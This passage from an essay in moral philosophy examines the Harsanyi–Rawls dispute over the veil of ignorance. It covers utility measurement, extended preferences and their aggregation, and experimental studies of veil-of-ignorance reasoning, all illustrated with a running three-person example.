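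Harsanyi also had an argument that doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three assumptions. Each person's ranking of gambles, by what is good for her, obeys the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The overall ranking, by what is good for everyone together, obeys them too. And if one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, and better for somebody, it is better overall. Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking must then follow a sum of individual utilities. Since this argument needs no imagined observer, his conclusion may depend more on assumptions about risk than on imagination.

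Greaves mentions the economist Peter Diamond among the critics who doubt that an impartial ranking should obey the axioms. To illustrate Diamond's objection, suppose two equally needy tenants apply for one flat, and whoever gets it has a utility of 1 while the other has 0. The mean utility is 0.5 whether Ruth gives the flat to the first tenant or tosses a coin, but many people think the coin is fairer. They and those who see no difference may disagree even if both groups know exactly how much each tenant wants the flat.

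### Why Rawls refused to calculate

In Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first edition 1971), the people behind the veil choose principles for the main institutions of their society. They know less than Harsanyi's observer does. They don't know their talents, their tastes, how they feel about risk, or the odds of ending up in any position. They compare shares of what Rawls called primary goods, such as income, liberties and opportunities, which are useful to people with very different aims. So, unlike Harsanyi's observer, they do not imagine each life from the inside, though both start from the thought "I could be any of them".

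Harsanyi's observer gives himself an equal chance of being each person, but Rawls thought that people in this position had no basis for assigning probabilities. Having no reason to think one identity more likely than another was, he thought, too weak a ground for a decision that would shape their whole lives and that they would have to justify to their descendants. They also choose only once. A gambler who takes a good bet a hundred times can expect to come out ahead, but whoever turns out to be Daniel under the first plan has no later chance to make up the loss.

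Rawls therefore recommended maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. He didn't think it was a good rule for most decisions, but he thought it made sense when people could not estimate the odds, cared little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and might otherwise end up with an outcome they could hardly accept. If a 6 is a decent life and a 1 is a ruined one, the chance of a 10 may not be worth the risk of a 1.

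He also thought that people should agree only to principles they could keep to afterwards, whoever they turned out to be. Under the first plan, Daniel would have to accept his ruin because it made two landlords more comfortable. Rawls complained that utilitarians do not take the separateness of persons seriously. (This is the distinction that Petersen thought would blur for minds able to copy themselves.)

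Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In one example, a New Yorker with a tedious, badly paid job gets an offer of a much better one in Chicago, but has to fly there to take it. The worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so someone who followed maximin would stay in New York. Rawls answered that he had never meant the rule for small decisions like this one.

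The problem can arise in large decisions too. Suppose a third plan would give Ruth and Martin 10 each and Daniel 5.9. A strict follower of maximin would still choose 6 for everyone, even though Ruth and Martin would each get four points less and Daniel only a tenth of a point more. Rawls might say that 5.9 is also a decent life, so the conditions that make maximin reasonable do not hold. But then the people behind the veil have to decide how bad a life must be before they refuse to risk it, and they could disagree about that.

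Harsanyi could also say that his equal odds express impartiality and are not an estimate of anything, since an observer who gave himself a 90 per cent chance of being Ruth would be favouring her. Rawls could accept this and still deny that being impartial means treating people's lives as outcomes of a lottery. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two men had different moral ideals and chose different models to represent them. Rawls wanted to model autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, whereas Harsanyi wanted to model impersonality. If Moehler is right, imagining Daniel's life more vividly would not have settled their dispute.

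### What utility numbers measure

So far, the numbers have stood for both utilities and how well lives go. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not shown that these are the same.

Harsanyi's utilities are named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed how to derive them from choices between gambles. Suppose Daniel can have either a life at level 6 for certain or a gamble between a life at level 10 and a life at level 1. We raise the chance of the level 10 life until he is indifferent between the two options. If that happens at 67 per cent, the level 6 life has a utility of 0.67 on a scale where the level 1 life has a utility of 0 and the level 10 life has a utility of 1.

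People can agree about how well each life goes and still need different odds before they give up a certain 6 for a gamble between a 10 and a 1. Someone whose utilities equal the well-being numbers would need a chance of (6 − 1)/(10 − 1), or about 56 per cent, of getting the 10. A more cautious person, whose utilities are the square roots of those numbers, would need (√6 − √1)/(√10 − √1), or about 67.0 per cent. Behind Harsanyi's veil, the first plan offers a two-thirds chance (66.7 per cent) of a 10, so the first person would take the gamble and the second would narrowly refuse it.

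Suppose that Ruth, Martin and Daniel are all cautious in this way. The observer takes on their tastes along with their lives, so he uses the square roots and chooses the second plan, by 2.45 to 2.44. Classical utilitarians would choose the first, because total well-being is 21 under that plan and only 18 under the second. Harsanyi's observer would instead agree with prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the philosopher John Broome calls this worry about what the numbers mean "the standard objection".

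Harsanyi replied that if we should always maximise a sum of these utilities, then declining to call them welfare was a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation" for hiding that we were utilitarians. Sen said that his own welfare numbers came from introspection and did not have to match anyone's choices between gambles.

Greaves thinks that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right not to be troubled by it. She argues that before decision theory, people who talked about well-being had not settled how to measure differences in it. They could say that a 6 was better than a 1 and worse than a 10, but their usage didn't determine whether the step from 1 to 6 was bigger than the step from 6 to 10. Similarly, someone who says that one earthquake was bigger than another may not have decided whether she means its magnitude or the energy it released, and a small difference in magnitude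 can be a very large difference in energy. On this view, Harsanyi gave the vague word "well-being" a precise meaning rather than confusing it with utility.

This may well be the right account of the word, but somebody still has to choose between the two plans. Martin will want the first plan if he trusts his own sense that the two landlords' gains under it outweigh Daniel's loss. Ruth can point out that all three people would prefer a guaranteed 6 to an equal chance of each of the three lives. To defend his choice, Martin has to say that the observer should sometimes override people's own attitudes to risk. He can say this without being wrong about how anyone's life feels.

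Economists have continued the argument. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) acknowledged that Broome and Mathias Risse had found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still did not side with Harsanyi. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) instead start with a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes and assume that it can extend to gambles while still satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. Under that assumption, his theorem ranks outcomes by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum.

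Harsanyi also needed weights that put Ruth's and Daniel's utilities on one scale before he could add them up. If we halve all of Daniel's utilities, he will make the same choices between gambles as before, so we can't tell from those choices which set of numbers to use. But if we use square roots for all three people and then halve Daniel's, the first plan has the higher total, 6.82 to 6.12.

### Preferring to be someone else

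Harsanyi hoped that the observer's own preferences would supply the scale. An extended preference is a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. For example, Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, imagine Makena, who likes meat, and Laurence, who likes fish. Makena may prefer being herself and eating meat to being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating fish. In preferring this, she compares two people's lives. If she also has preferences between gambles over such lives, she can measure the differences between them.

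One might object that Makena cannot be Laurence and knows it. Greaves and Lederman reply that people often prefer things they know will not happen. For example, a patient who knows she will stay ill would still rather be well. We also have to make sense of a madman who thinks that *he* is David Hume, even if he knows that the man with his own name is not. Whatever account works for his belief should also work for Makena's preference.

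If Makena and Laurence have different extended preferences, however, they will put the same lives on different scales. Harsanyi argued that everyone's extended preferences are fundamentally the same. Suppose one person would rather have a life of adventure and a taste for it, while another would rather have a quiet life and a taste for that. Something in their biology or history must explain the difference, and anyone with the same biology and history would have the same tastes. Harsanyi thought we should add these causes to the description of each life. People would then be comparing combinations of a life, the taste for it and the causes of that taste, and they would all rank these combinations the same way.

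### A cause and an object

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this confuses what makes you prefer something with what you prefer. He imagines someone who cares more about comfort and less about excitement as she gets older. If t is her age, c her comfort and e her excitement, we can represent her preferences with either of two formulas:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

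V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e

The second formula is the first divided by t/100, so at any given age both rank combinations of comfort and excitement in the same order. We can't tell from either formula whether she likes getting older. Age affects her preferences in both, but they are preferences about comfort and excitement. Suppose she has 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, and we use logarithms to base 10. Between the ages of 25 and 75, U rises from 1.25 to 1.75 while V falls from 5 to about 2.33. If a higher number meant that she preferred being that age, she would prefer being old according to U and young according to V.

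Harsanyi's packages have the same problem. A single formula could in principle predict everyone's extended preferences from their biology and history, but it would represent many rankings, one for each history, just as Broome's formula represents one ranking at 25 and another at 75.

Broome uses himself as an example. He would rather be an academic with an academic's character than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's character, because an academic has some small chance of adding to knowledge. He knows that as a financial adviser he would not value knowledge as he does now. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference, even after considering what made each of them that way. Broome's career gave him his values, and he still has them when he imagines lives in which he would not.

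Broome finds another argument mixed in with Harsanyi's. If you took on all of Daniel's characteristics, nothing of your own personality would remain, so being Daniel would be exactly as good for you, or for anyone else, as it is for him. Broome accepts this, but not the conclusion that everyone who is rational and well informed will prefer the better life. He values knowledge, the financial adviser values opulence, and he doubts that either of them is irrational, misinformed or even objectively wrong. He suspects that people who draw this conclusion assume that only one thing, such as happiness, makes a life good. Each life would then contain a definite amount of it, and informed people could hardly disagree about which had more.

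Pearce makes that assumption openly. Without it, two minds could understand both careers perfectly and still prefer different ones.

### Combining observers who disagree

If observers rank lives differently, perhaps we can combine their rankings. Greaves and Lederman show that even unanimous observers can cause trouble. Suppose Olga and Neil can each work long or short hours, and rank the four possible lives as follows:

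| Observer | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olga | Neil, short hours | Olga, long hours | Olga, short hours | Neil, long hours |
| Neil | Olga, short hours | Neil, long hours | Neil, short hours | Olga, long hours |

Each wants long hours for themselves. If people are the authorities on their own lives, Olga is better off with long hours than with short ones, and so is Neil. But both observers would rather be Olga with short hours than Neil with long ones, and would rather be Neil with short hours than Olga with long ones. If we respect these shared preferences too, the ranking becomes circular. Olga with long hours is better off than Olga with short hours, who is better off than Neil with long hours, who is better off than Neil with short hours, who is better off than Olga with long hours.

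Harsanyi's principle of acceptance prevents this. It requires anyone who imagines being Neil to accept Neil's own ranking of the lives he might lead, so Olga cannot rank Neil's short hours above his long ones. But she can accept his whole ranking and still disagree with him about whether his best life is better than hers.

In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) examine ways of settling such disagreements. The simplest counts one life as at least as good as another only if every observer ranks it at least as high. But a single person who thinks education makes a life worse can then stop us from saying that an educated life is better than an otherwise similar uneducated one. In a sizeable country, somebody would object to almost any comparison, so we could hardly ever say that one person was better off than another.

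Greaves and Lederman prove that many less obvious rules have the same defect. Suppose a rule respects unanimous preferences, treats all observers alike, never ranks lives in a circle, and compares any two lives using only the observers' rankings of those two. If the observers' rankings can vary enough, the rule gives every observer a veto. Their theorem resembles the economist Kenneth Arrow's result about voting, but doesn't assume that the rule can compare every pair of lives.

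They recommend that defenders of extended preferences give up the requirement that the ranking of two lives depend only on how observers compare those two. For example, five observers might rank the lives of an academic, a banker and a lighthouse keeper, giving two points to their first choice and one to their second. If three rank them academic, banker, keeper and two rank them banker, keeper, academic, the banker beats the academic by seven points to six. If those two observers then move the keeper to last place, the academic beats the banker by eight points to seven, although nobody has changed their mind about whether the academic's life is better than the banker's.

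That isn't absurd, since an observer who puts a third life between two others may be showing how far apart she thinks they are. But other point systems would give other results. The observers might accept one such system as a fair procedure, as people with different values can accept a vote, without deciding that the losing side was wrong about the lives. Greaves and Lederman think that people who equate well-being with getting what one prefers should look for another way to compare lives.

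### Veils of ignorance in experiments

Even people who agreed behind the veil of ignorance would have to act once they knew who they were. Rabinowicz doubts that a conclusion reached by pretending will bind anyone who has stopped pretending: "pretence in, pretence out". Harsanyi's observer can perhaps pretend not to know who he is, but Ruth knows that she won't be the one who has to move.

*Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), by Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman, reports seven experiments, with 6,261 participants in total, on whether the exercise affects later choices. Some participants first considered a dilemma as though they did not know which person in it they would be. In the footbridge case, for instance, they imagined having a one in six chance of being the man who falls and a five in six chance of being one of the people on the track. These participants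 then answered the ordinary version of the same dilemma, this time deciding what should happen to other people.

Participants who had done the exercise later favoured the greater good more often than those who had not. The researchers found this in the footbridge case, a medical dilemma, a question about how self-driving cars should behave, and a choice between a more and a less effective charity to receive a real donation. Further comparisons suggested that practice with probabilities, ordinary perspective-taking and a wish to stick to one's first answer did not explain the results.

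This is some evidence against Rabinowicz's worry, because people's judgements changed after the pretence was over. But the donation experiment doesn't show that participants would give up anything of their own, because choosing the more effective charity cost them no more than choosing the other one. The footbridge case also can't help us choose between Harsanyi and Rawls, because somebody dies whatever happens. The worst-off person is equally badly off either way, so someone who looked only at the worst-off would have no preference.

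The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer came closer to comparing the two principles in the experiments described in *Choosing Justice* (1992). They put students into groups of five and taught them several ways of distributing income. A group could maximise the average, maximise the lowest income, or maximise the average while either guaranteeing everyone a minimum or limiting the gap between the richest and the poorest. The students discussed these principles and tried to agree unanimously on one. They knew that the researchers would then assign them to income classes at random and pay them according to the principle they had chosen.

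More than three-quarters of the groups chose to maximise the average with a guaranteed minimum. Some maximised the average without one, as Harsanyi would have recommended, and almost none chose to maximise the lowest income. But the students were choosing how to divide modest payments, while Rawls had defended his principle by arguing that people behind the veil might otherwise face lives they could not accept. Talking until everyone agreed may also have pushed the groups towards a compromise.

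The groups that chose a guaranteed minimum set it at different levels. If Ruth, Martin and Daniel agreed to maximise the average as long as nobody fell below 5, they would choose the second plan. If they set the minimum at 1, they would choose the first.
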